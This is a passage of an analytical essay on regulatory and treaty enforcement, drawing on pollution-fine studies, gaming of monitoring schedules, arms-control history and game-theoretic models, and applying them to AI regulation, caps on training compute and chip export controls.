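A threat of prosecution deters only firms that believe it, and most firms have to judge it by what happens to others. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, measured how much these examples affect compliance. They followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills in 23 regulatory jurisdictions from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report every month how much of two common water pollutants it released. Just under half of the mills exceeded a limit at least once. There were 423 violations and 24 fines, which averaged $48,000 each, or about $2,700 per violation.

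Shimshack and Ward compared a mill's chance of violating in the year after any fine in its jurisdiction with its chance at other times, controlling for the season, the state, inspections and the mill's own average record. One fine reduced the jurisdiction's violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that were not fined improved almost as much as the fined mill. In the second year the estimated reduction was 27%, but this was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

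Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect on violations, and an extra inspection reduced them much less than an extra fine did. Issuing a fine mattered more than its size. In a second version of the analysis, doubling a fine would lower violations by only about another 7%.

Fines averaging $2,700 per violation are unlikely to have worried a large paper mill. The mills seem to have reacted to learning that their regulator was willing to fine at all, much as a completed audit in Lukyanov's model shows the firm that its inspector is functioning. The effect also faded in the second year, which fits this explanation because a mill that has seen no fines for a while has reason to think the regulator has relaxed.

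Eight of the 23 authorities imposed all 24 fines, so a few unusual cases could have influenced the estimate. Regulators also tend to fine after a bad spell, when violations might have fallen anyway. Shimshack and Ward thought this unlikely to matter, because bad spells faded within about three months and fines came more than five months after the violation on average.

The self-reports are a bigger worry. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the factories had missed most violations, and here the mills reported on themselves. If a fine scared mills into hiding violations, it would appear to have worked. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported more violations in months when an inspector visited, as they might if they hid violations at other times. But inspectors had to discuss each visit with management beforehand, so a mill could have cleaned up before the inspector arrived, and the test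 would not have detected violations it hid in other months.

### Penalties that rise with a plant's record

American air pollution rules formally sort plants into two tiers by compliance record, as in Harrington's model. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states can list a plant with repeated or especially serious violations as a "high priority violator". The plant then faces more inspections and higher fines, and it leaves the list only after resolving every outstanding violation.

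*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes an oil refinery in Texas. In 2011 a closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals, and regulators put the refinery on the list. When it had a small release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, regulators doubled the usual fine. More releases and fines followed until the refinery made two investments in pollution control and monitoring. It came off the list in 2013.

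To measure the list's effect, Blundell and colleagues used data on nearly all plants in highly polluting industries from 2007 to 2013, about 2.3 million quarterly observations. They first estimated how likely regulators were to inspect, fine or list a plant, given its record. They then used the timing of plants' investments in cleaner equipment to infer how burdensome these measures were to different plants. For example, a plant that invests soon after being listed presumably considers staying on the list worse than paying for the equipment. Finally, they simulated how the same plants would behave if regulators ignored their records.

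Without record-based targeting, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. Keeping damage at its current level would take over six times as much in fines. The Purdue experiment would suggest much smaller gains from targeting, because students there reacted to Harrington's scheme less sharply than the theory predicted. A refinery has more at stake than a student in an experiment, and a plant that installs new equipment usually keeps it, so one well-timed threat can reduce pollution for years.

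The simulation is also the study's main weakness, because no American regulator stopped looking at records during those years. The estimates depend on the model's assumption about how plants weigh future fines against the cost of investing. If some plants invested for unrelated reasons, such as a new owner or an ageing boiler that needed replacing, the list's estimated effect could include pollution cuts that would have happened without it. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than the exact percentages.

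The refinery did have time to respond, though. It spent roughly two years on the list, during which it went on having releases.

### Cleaner air on monitoring days

The evidence so far relies on violations that firms reported or inspectors found. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared official monitoring with an independent measurement. US counties must keep fine particles in the air below national limits. To save money, many monitoring stations sampled the air only every sixth day, on a schedule the EPA published a year ahead. Zou used a NASA satellite to measure particles around 1,193 of these stations on all days from 2001 to 2013.

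The air was 1.6% cleaner on monitoring days, about the same as the difference between weekends and weekdays. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit. There was also no gap around stations that sampled every day, or around stations that followed the six-day calendar for pollutants without a legal limit. When a station closed, its gap disappeared because pollution rose on the former monitoring days. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on monitoring days when the county was at risk of exceeding the limit, without emitting more on other days to compensate.

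Reducing pollution on monitored days required coordination, and local governments had a motive to provide it. A county that exceeds the limit faces stricter permits for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. Local authorities, which were supposed to help the EPA enforce the limit, sometimes helped their area get around it.

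In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

The satellite data in Zou's study cannot show which plants cut their emissions, because the satellite passes only once a day, at about 10.30 a.m., and measures the whole column of air over an area ten kilometres across. Areas with many wood product factories, which often run below capacity and so have room to adjust, tended to have larger gaps, but this evidence is only circumstantial. City warnings explain at most a small part of the effect, since the monitoring calendar influenced only about 100 of the more than 6,000 warnings.

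More frequent monitoring seems to remove most of the problem. The gap was below 0.3% around stations that sampled every third day, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Daily sampling would have cost about $20,000 more per station each year than sampling every sixth day. Keeping the calendar secret might have cost less, though Zou did not test this. An AI regulator that announced its test dates would give developers the same opportunity these counties had.

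### The American retreat since 2025

The United States is now an unplanned test of whether compliance with environmental rules outlasts their enforcement. The Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group that wants stricter enforcement, reports a steep fall in lawsuits, penalties and settlements in *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump's Second Term*. Reilly (2026), in *Watchdog*, gives the group's lawsuit counts for earlier presidential terms. But the EPA's own *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) describes a strong year.

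| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Civil lawsuits filed for the EPA, year from 20 January 2025 (Environmental Integrity Project) | 16 | 67 in 2021 and 86 in 2017 |
| Civil cases concluded, fiscal year 2025 (EPA) | 2,127 | Most in nine years |
| Inspections, fiscal year 2025 (EPA) | Nearly 8,300 | Second most in eight years |
| Defendants charged with crimes, fiscal year 2025 (EPA) | 156 | Most since 2016 |
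| Civil penalties, fiscal year 2025 (EPA) | $652 million | $525 million of it from one company, Hino Motors |

Both accounts can be accurate. Fiscal year 2025 began in October 2024, almost four months before the change of president, and large cases take years to build. Cynthia Giles, who ran EPA enforcement under President Obama, credited the Biden administration with 93% of the year's civil penalties and court-ordered or agreed clean-up work, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*. The count of concluded cases also gives every case equal weight, and more than 300 of them concerned water systems' inventories of their pipes. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the administration's policy, points out in *Zeldin Wants You to Think His EPA Is Serious About Environmental Enforcement* that the number of cases concluded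 in court, the EPA's strongest kind, was at its lowest.

A wider comparison also suggests a real decline. EDGI's *Making America Polluted Again*, a report by researchers who track federal environmental data, examined 24 measures of enforcement since 2005 and found that 14 were at their weakest or second weakest in 2025. Enforcement capacity has also shrunk and may take years to rebuild. Inside Climate News' *Under Trump, EPA's Enforcement of Environmental Laws Collapses, Report Finds* reports that at least a third of the Justice Department's environmental lawyers have left.

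Under its new "compliance first" policy, the EPA tries to get a plant back into compliance quickly before turning to penalties. Norway did much the same with its warning letters, but it backed them with prosecution. Norway has less than 2% of the American population, yet its authority filed 17 formal accusations in 2001, one more than the number of civil suits filed for the EPA in a whole year. The comparison is loose, because American regulators can also impose penalties without going to court and the states bring their own cases, but it suggests that federal warnings may now be backed by little enforcement.

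All these figures measure enforcement activity rather than violation rates, so they don't show how compliance has changed. The earlier studies point in different directions. If Shimshack and Ward's estimate still holds, a fine from late 2024 had lost more than half of its effect by 2026, and water violations should already be rising. But Nyborg and Telle note that pollution-control equipment often costs a lot to install and then makes it cheaper to stay within the limits. Factories that bought such equipment under stricter governments may well keep using it, at least until it needs replacing.

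The states already do much of the enforcement and could also make up for some of the federal decline, but the evidence from Louisiana is not promising. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Louisiana Failing to Require Cleanup of Industrial Air Pollution Violations* (2026) found that the state's environmental department was taking years to respond to violations around Lake Charles, a centre of the petrochemical industry. The report covers only one state and comes from a critic, and the slow responses may predate the federal decline.

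Self-reports will be a poor guide to future compliance. A company that expects no lawsuit has less reason to comply and less reason to report honestly, so reported violations could stay flat while real ones rise. Satellite readings like Zou's would be harder to manipulate, but they can show only that the air over an area got worse, not that anyone broke a rule.

### What does not carry over to AI

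Shimshack and Ward's 217 mills made similar products and released the same two pollutants, with about nine mills to a jurisdiction. When one mill paid a fine, the others in its jurisdiction learned something about their own risk. The half-dozen frontier developers would certainly all hear about a fine on one of them, but they might learn less from it, because a fine for a missing training summary is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that skipped a safety test. The regulator would also learn less, since the AI Office may impose only a handful of fines in its first years, and even the mill study's 24 fines over nine years left the size of the effect uncertain.

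Warnings and rising penalties suit harms that are small and frequent. A mill that exceeds its limit one month does some damage, but the regulator can wait to see whether it does so again. The Texas refinery released pollutants several more times before its investments ended the problem. A developer could train and release several models in the same two years. If its first serious violation let someone steal the weights of a dangerous model, a heavier fine for the second would come too late. A pollution filter also keeps working after inspectors turn their attention elsewhere, but a developer has few similar safeguards. It has to repeat its safety tests for every new model, so compliance could lapse with the next release.

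Environmental and AI rules probably differ most in how easily compliance can be measured. A water permit sets a numerical limit that anyone with a sample and a laboratory can check. No sample or satellite image can show whether a company properly tested a model for its ability to help build a biological weapon. Norwegian inspectors did work closer to an AI regulator's, since they spent most of their time on routines and maintenance, and they found something wrong in four inspections out of five. But they could compare each factory with a permit written for it, while the AI Office would be inspecting companies under a law whose scope is still disputed, including whether it covers testing before release.

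## Treaties whose breaches were tolerated

Unlike a pollution regulator, which can take a factory to court for refusing to comply, a government that catches another government breaking a treaty usually has no court that can impose a penalty. It has to respond itself, by suspending its own obligations, cutting off trade or aid or, in the extreme case, using force, and often it does nothing. Enforcing any international limit on AI training would depend on the same few responses.

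### Enforcement without a court

Suppose two states agree to limit their arms, and each gains 10 a year as long as both comply. A state that secretly cheats for a year gains an extra 15. If the other state finds out, it stops complying for n years, during which neither gains anything from the agreement, and then both return to it. Each state values next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's. Cheating therefore costs it

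10 × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

If δ is 0.95, a cheater loses 9.5 from one year of retaliation, which is less than the 15 it gained. It would lose 18.5 from two years, so the threat of two years is enough to make it comply. The agreement needs no court, because each state would lose more from the end of cooperation than it could gain by cheating.

Permanent retaliation, the heaviest punishment of this kind, deters cheating only if g ≤ bδ/(1 − δ), where b is the yearly benefit and g is the gain from violation. In the example, δ must be at least 0.6. A government that expects to lose power or go to war within a year or two may value the future less than this, and then no threat to end the agreement will stop it. Poor monitoring also weakens deterrence. At a δ of 0.95, the cheater loses 190 under permanent retaliation, but if the other state has only a 5% chance of noticing, the expected loss is 9.5,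 which is less than the gain from violation.

### Punishing on uncertain evidence

A state is rarely sure whether its treaty partner has committed a breach. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyzes this problem in a cartel, whose members cannot sue each other either. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals sell. A low price may mean that a rival is secretly selling more, or only that demand is weak. The cartel can survive if every firm responds to a very low price by competing freely for a while and then restricting its output again. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, but price wars still break out when weak demand pushes the price that low.

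The arms agreement works the same way if monitoring sometimes gives false alarms. Let a be the chance of an alarm in a year when a state cheats, and f the chance in a year when it complies. If every alarm leads to n years without cooperation, the agreement is worth

V = b / (1 − δ + δf(1 − δⁿ))

to each state, and neither will cheat as long as

g ≤ δ(a − f)(1 − δⁿ)V

When a is 60% and f is 5%, two years of retaliation no longer deter cheating, and the states need four. They then cooperate for an average of 20 years before a false alarm, and spend about one year in six not cooperating. The agreement is worth 170 to each state, compared with 200 if monitoring were perfect. Since nobody cheats, every act of retaliation punishes an innocent state. But if the two governments stopped retaliating for that reason, cheating would go unpunished and both would start to cheat.

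They can do better by responding only to strong signs of cheating. If this lowers a to 40% and f to 1%, they need five years of retaliation instead of four, but false alarms come only once a century and the agreement is worth 192. An agreement that overlooks doubtful cases can therefore work better than one that pursues them all, as long as clear cases still have consequences.

### Why states mostly keep their treaties

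Governments may not calculate like this at all. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states generally try to keep their treaties and seldom break them deliberately. Breaches can happen because treaty language is ambiguous, because a government lacks the money or staff to do what it promised, or because changes to an economy take time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported how much they used, as the treaty required. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help. Technical assistance did some good in these cases, but sanctions would have achieved little.

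The managerial school, as its critics named it, accepts partial enforcement as normal. Chayes and Chayes compared treaties to American speed limits, which drivers on interstate highways exceed by perhaps ten miles an hour on average without much concern from the police. In their view, a breach matters if it threatens the treaty's basic bargain. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles required early-warning radars to be at the edge of a country, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States protested for years and tied progress on other arms agreements to the radar, but it never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government finally admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Neither side had deployed the missile defences that the treaty was meant to prevent.

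Before Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet Union had built other radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, where their legality was arguable, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this lack of reaction encouraged the Soviet Union to choose Krasnoyarsk for the later radar.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that compliance is high because most treaties require little. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid those they expect to break, so a high compliance rate cannot show that enforcement is unnecessary. Downs and colleagues proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how much it changes what states would have done without it.

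In their model of a tariff treaty, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and value each period at 95% of the one before. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5% cut in tariffs. Deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's value, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than 37.19%.

Several treaties look shallow by this standard. The SALT II agreement of 1979 allowed the superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Most of the early cuts in ozone-damaging gases came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. Trade rules became deeper over time, and their enforcement grew stronger. Under the old world trade system, a country could veto a ruling against itself, but the World Trade Organization made retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

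Downs and colleagues had more trouble explaining the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War, which cut weapons steeply without formal penalties. They suggested that political change in Moscow had made the cuts less of a sacrifice. That may be right, but it also shows how hard their theory is to disprove, since nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. Chayes and Chayes faced the same difficulty and acknowledged that the general level of compliance cannot be measured. Their three excuses for noncompliance do not always fit. Under the Gothenburg Protocol, a 1999 treaty on air pollution, the obligations were clear and countries had enough time to meet them, and those with more political capacity complied no better than the rest.

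Both schools cite the rules on oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea. Officials could hardly check this, and many ships discharged several times the limit. After 1978, new tankers had to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all complied. Chayes and Chayes stress that port officials could easily see the tanks. Downs and colleagues stress that officials could also detain a ship, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Both changes came together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to compliance, though many owners would probably not have bought expensive tanks if violations were visible but had no consequence.

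The managerial approach suits treaties that states gain little by violating. A cap on AI training would be a deep treaty for any state that believed more training would bring it a decisive lead, so Downs and colleagues' argument would fully apply.

### What follows detection

Before most modern arms treaties existed, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. His better-known 1961 article asked what happens after a violation is detected. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), Iklé expected world opinion to have little effect because people soon forget. He also thought the injured government might hesitate, because a firm response could endanger other policies that it cared about more.

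Iklé distinguished responses that restore the military balance from those that leave the violator worse off than before. Restoring the balance does not deter violations. Suppose a state would gain 20 units from an undetected violation and has a 90% chance of being caught. If getting caught merely returns it to where it started, it still gains 2 on average, so it has an incentive to try. Iklé summed up the violator's position as "heads you lose, tails we're even". An additional loss of just over 2 when caught would remove the incentive, but at a detection rate of 50% that loss would have to exceed 20. Imposing such a loss also means higher military spending for the injured state and a greater risk of an arms race.

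Treaties with many members are also harder to enforce. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states cared little about North Korea's nuclear violations and East Asian states cared little about Iraq's. When a breach threatens only some members, too few governments may be willing to take on the burden of responding.

### Inspections that reveal too much

States often refuse better inspections even when they intend to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it.

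In their model, one state may arm secretly and the other monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that monitoring exposes it if it has not yet succeeded, G the gain from success, k the cost of the effort, and S the most that the arming state can gain from keeping the deal. Leaving out discounting, the state complies if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

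The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating, which is exposed either by monitoring or when it succeeds. If S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 10%, monitoring must catch at least 33% of secret efforts per period. If λ is 20%, it must catch 88%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring. But closer monitoring reveals more secrets, and beyond some point the inspecting state would rather exploit them than keep the deal. If that point comes before monitoring is good enough to deter cheating, no deal is possible.

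A breach of inspection rules can lead to war even when the breach that matters most has stopped. Iraq is the clearest example. It had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at presidential palaces and at the office that handled both weapons concealment and Saddam Hussein's personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, but American officials mostly read his refusals as proof that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

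Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown France how poorly prepared British forces were. The naval limits held for more than a decade even though countries violated the tonnage rules. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons instead of the permitted 33,000, and Japan cheated more systematically.

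Careful design can sometimes make it possible to check compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty instead relied on narrower checks, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the other missiles worked.

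### When overlooking a small breach is rational

Even a government that could punish a breach may gain by waiting. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) models a challenger who can make a small attack and then a larger one. Some challengers are committed to the small attack whatever happens, and some of those will stop there. Opportunists attack only if they expect to gain from it.

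Suppose that 20% of challengers are committed, and that any challenger who tries to stop after the small attack has a 50% chance of being drawn into the larger one. Half of the committed challengers then go on to the larger attack. The small attack is worth 0.5 to an opportunist and the larger one is worth 1, so the defender must threaten a loss of 1.5. If it threatens to punish the small attack, it will have to do so in 20% of cases. If it threatens to punish only the larger one, it will have to act in just 10% of cases, because opportunists still stay away. Making both attacks would gain them nothing after the punishment, and planning to stop after the small one would gain them 0.5 but carry a 50% chance of losing 1.5. Waiting for the larger attack also shows the defender which kind of challenger it faces.

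Tolerating small attacks works only if opportunists believe the threat to punish large ones. When a government can easily back out of that threat, weak governments do, and a strong one may need to punish a small attack to show that it isn't weak. Letting a small attack pass then reveals weakness and invites a larger one. A government can therefore safely overlook minor treaty breaches if it has firmly committed itself to punishing major ones.

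Levine and Ohanian apply the first result to the Munich agreement of 1938 and to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. In their reading, Neville Chamberlain was committed to resisting a second attack but was unlucky to face Hitler, whom no threat would have stopped. The model fits these cases rather too easily, because the challenger's type is assigned after the outcome is known. It also assumes that punishing a breach harms the defender equally at both stages, which is a serious flaw when the small breach makes the violator stronger.

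### German rearmament, 1919–1935

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks, submarines and an air force. In the 1920s Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union and supported illegal reserve units. These breaches were small compared with what came later, and the Allies knew about many of them. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until January 1927 and left only weeks after the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the country's military cooperation with the Soviet Union.

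In 1925, Britain and France delayed their withdrawal from the Cologne area because Germany had not disarmed as required, but they left once relations improved. Coe and Vaynman found that both governments thought the inspections had worked, and that British officials worried about losing sight of German forces as the inspections wound down.

In March 1935, Hitler openly announced an air force and conscription for an army of 36 divisions. Britain, France and Italy condemned this in April, but in June Britain signed a naval agreement allowing Germany a fleet of up to 35% of British tonnage, far above the Versailles limit. German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland the next year, and again no country responded with force.

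Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles under duress and gained little from it, so threatening to end the agreement gave the other parties no leverage. Only force or the fear of it could have upheld the limits, and using force became riskier as Germany rearmed. Besides the tolerance of breaches, the Depression, Hitler's rise and a widespread British belief that the treaty had been unfair all contributed to its collapse. But the hidden breaches of the 1920s had a larger effect than their size suggested, because they gave the later army trained specialists.

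### The EU's deficit rules, 2003–2024

EU rules tell governments to keep their annual deficits within 3% of national income and provide for fines on euro countries that persistently fail. In 2003, Germany and France both had deficits of around 4%, and their published figures showed it. The European Commission wanted to move closer to fines, but the finance ministers had to decide, and several of them might need similar leniency later. In November 2003, they suspended the proceedings against both countries. The EU's highest court annulled that decision in 2004 but could not make the ministers punish either country, and in 2005 governments loosened the rules.

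Greece then turned out to have understated its deficits for years. After the debt crisis that followed, a 2011 reform made fines harder for ministers to block. The reform made little difference. When Spain and Portugal missed their deficit targets in 2016, the EU set their fines at zero. The EU was more willing to punish false figures than excessive deficits. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018 for misreported statistics.

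The rule still survived. In 2011, 24 countries were under the excessive deficit procedure, and by mid-2019 none were. Economic recovery explains much of this improvement, and some governments had feared lenders more than the Commission. The EU suspended the rules during the pandemic. A reform in 2024 kept the 3% limit but reduced the fines and gave each country its own spending plan, with four to seven years to bring its finances into line. That July, the EU opened new procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy, for exceeding the limit. This looks like a stable system with large swings, in which governments keep the limit but repeatedly rewrite the requirements around it. Loosening those requirements can lower the violation rate without changing anyone's conduct, as can loosening the safety frameworks that AI developers may revise under California's SB 53.

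### North Korea's nuclear programme, 1992–2006

North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade it to build nuclear weapons, and admitted international inspectors in 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium, a bomb material, than the small amount it had declared. It refused the inspectors access to two waste sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

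The United States considered sanctions and military strikes, but a war would have endangered millions of people in South Korea. In 1994 the United States negotiated the Agreed Framework instead. North Korea froze its plutonium production under inspection, and in return received fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions played an important part in bringing about the agreement.

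In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The extent of that work was uncertain at the time. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and restarted its plutonium plant. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

Critics of the 1994 deal say it rewarded a violator, and its defenders say it prevented a large plutonium stockpile. Both may be right. The 2002 response was flawed because it punished a hidden breach of uncertain size by ending an agreement that was still restraining a larger and better-known programme. It also left the outside world without inspectors in the country. In the repeated game, cooperation resumes after a few years of punishment, but North Korea used those years to build a weapon, which made every later punishment more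 dangerous.

### The return of a banned gas

CFC-11, a gas once common in refrigerators and insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about a quarter after 2012, which pointed to new, unreported production. Investigators from an environmental group then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the gas. In 2019, researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China.

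No government imposed trade sanctions. China disputed some of the findings but inspected factories and closed illegal producers. Global emissions fell sharply in 2019, almost to their level before the rise. This was nearly seven years after the rise began, but the delay did limited damage to the ozone layer because production did not continue longer.

Of the four cases, this one best supports the managerial school. Private companies had broken the rule, the Chinese government had its own reasons to stop them, and outside evidence helped it do so. The violation could also be detected without inspectors in China, which avoided Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. But enforcement succeeded partly because legal substitutes existed, so China gave up little by enforcing the ban. A government protecting a valuable military programme would have behaved differently.

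Whether successive breaches made enforcement harder seems to explain more of the difference between the four outcomes than how long others tolerated them. Germany's 2003 deficit did not make it harder to fine in 2004, and CFC-11 gave China no means of resisting inspection. German rearmament and North Korean plutonium did make later enforcement harder. With breaches of that kind, an enforcer that waits for more evidence can lose the ability to act on it.

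### Breaches that stayed hidden

All four breaches were eventually discovered, so they are a biased sample. The Soviet Union broke the 1972 ban on biological weapons for about two decades with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Outsiders learned its scale mainly from defectors. Coe and Vaynman recount that Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. If chance exposed these programmes, others may remain undetected.

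Ten known secret breaches imply about 40 in total if other states discover a quarter of them, or about 20 if they discover half. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and the hidden cases probably differ from the known ones, perhaps because they are smaller, better concealed or more recent. Governments sometimes keep quiet about a breach they have detected, to protect their sources or to avoid encouraging others, and historians may then mistake tolerance for ignorance.

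Undetected breaches are missing from the record, which makes compliance look better than it was. Their absence also distorts the record of how states respond, since states do not retaliate against breaches they have not noticed. A count of known violations that ended peacefully is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if monitoring suddenly improved and exposed many at once.

### How much time a limit on AI training would leave

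An international cap on training compute would work only if other states could detect and stop a forbidden project before it finished, because a trained model is easy to copy and hard to take back.

The time available depends on the size of the project. SB 53, for example, sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, a project with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to reach the threshold, and one with the capacity of 100,000 would need 29 days.

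Suppose a hidden project needs ten months, and other states have a 20% chance of discovering it in any month. If they need eight months to confirm the evidence, agree on a response and carry it out, they must discover the project within the first two, and the chance of stopping it is 36%. Doubling the monthly detection rate to 40% raises the chance to 64%. Halving the response time to four months instead raises it to 74%. Governments could therefore gain more from preparing their response in advance than from a large improvement in monitoring. The cases above give little reason to expect a fast response, since the dispute over one Soviet radar went on for years.

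Better training methods would shorten the time further. If they halved the computing power needed for the same abilities, the project would finish in five months. With four months for the response, the chance of stopping it would fall from 74% to 20%. A fixed cap would become less useful each year even if every state respected it, so the states would need to keep lowering it.

For the largest projects, a month of training leaves no time to respond. Monitoring would have to begin earlier, with the construction of data centres and the supply of chips, where export controls already provide some experience. Outsiders can see large data centres from a distance, as they could battleships in the 1920s, but different uses of the computers inside can look alike, as civilian and military uses of the aircraft industry did then. Inspectors who examined a training run closely enough to judge it might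 also learn commercial or military secrets. Measuring only the amount of computing would reveal less, as the sensor at the missile factory did, but it would miss improvements in method.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The repeated game assumes that a cheater will still care about the agreement later. A government that expects its AI project to give it lasting dominance has no reason to care, because it expects that it will not need anything the other side could later withhold. The other side can then deter it only by threatening to stop the project.

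Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) built a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that any state racing for sole control of far more capable AI would face sabotage by its rivals, from covert cyberattacks on training to physical attacks on data centres. Since each state could wreck the other's project, neither would gain by racing. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought it largely existed already, and recommended making it safer by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and allowing more inspection.

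The proposal has an advantage over ordinary treaty enforcement because it requires no court and little trust, and it could work against a government that does not care about future cooperation. It also gives states a reason to accept monitoring, since a state that can prove it has no forbidden project is less likely to be attacked.

Critics doubt that the threat would be clear or effective enough. The forecaster Peter Wildeford questioned whether rivals could see how close a project was to a dangerous level, and whether sabotage would do more than delay it. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, objected to the comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under the AI proposal, a state has to strike first, on evidence about a project that may be years from success or have no hostile purpose.

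False alarms are the most serious problem. Suppose a state would lose 1,000 units if a rival's secret project succeeded, and expects to lose 50 through retaliation if it sabotages the project. On average, it gains by attacking once it thinks there is a 5% chance that the project is real and would succeed. If its estimates are accurate, 19 out of 20 attacks at that level of suspicion will be unnecessary. If it instead expects to lose 500 through retaliation, it will wait until the chance is 50%, which may be too late. A false alarm could lead to an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, whereas in Green and Porter's cartel it leads to a temporary price war.

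Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's ladder of responses reduces this danger, since a state could begin with a protest or a minor disruption. But a weak first response also gives the other side time to protect its project, so each side may see an advantage in acting early. Both would also have to agree on what counts as a violation. When the Soviet Union built radars in a place the treaty arguably allowed, the United States had time to wait and see what followed, but a state that believed it had only months to act might not be able to wait.

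## The record of AI chip export controls

No group of states has agreed to cap AI training, but since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's computing power by controlling its supply of chips. China never accepted this limit, so the US government cannot invoke an agreement when someone breaks the controls. It instead enforces them against companies, including manufacturers, distributors and cloud providers. Many of these companies are in third countries, where American officials need the host government's help to inspect a data centre.

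### What the rules forbid

Under the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The bureau tightened the rule in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China a weaker chip, the H20, which it had designed to comply. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and lifted that restriction in July.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system but never took effect in practice. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but formally withdrew most of it only 18 months later, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

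In January 2026 the bureau began deciding case by case whether to license sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as an H100 but has more memory. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse these licences. It kept that presumption for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's B200.

In November 2026 the government tightened the rule again. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States. They also need a licence for any country if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide Chinese companies with significant computing power, a threshold equal to roughly 760 H100s. Before then, Chinese companies had generally been free to rent chips abroad, so a company that could not import 10,000 H100s could often use 10,000 in Malaysia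 without anyone breaking the law.

### Legalising part of the trade

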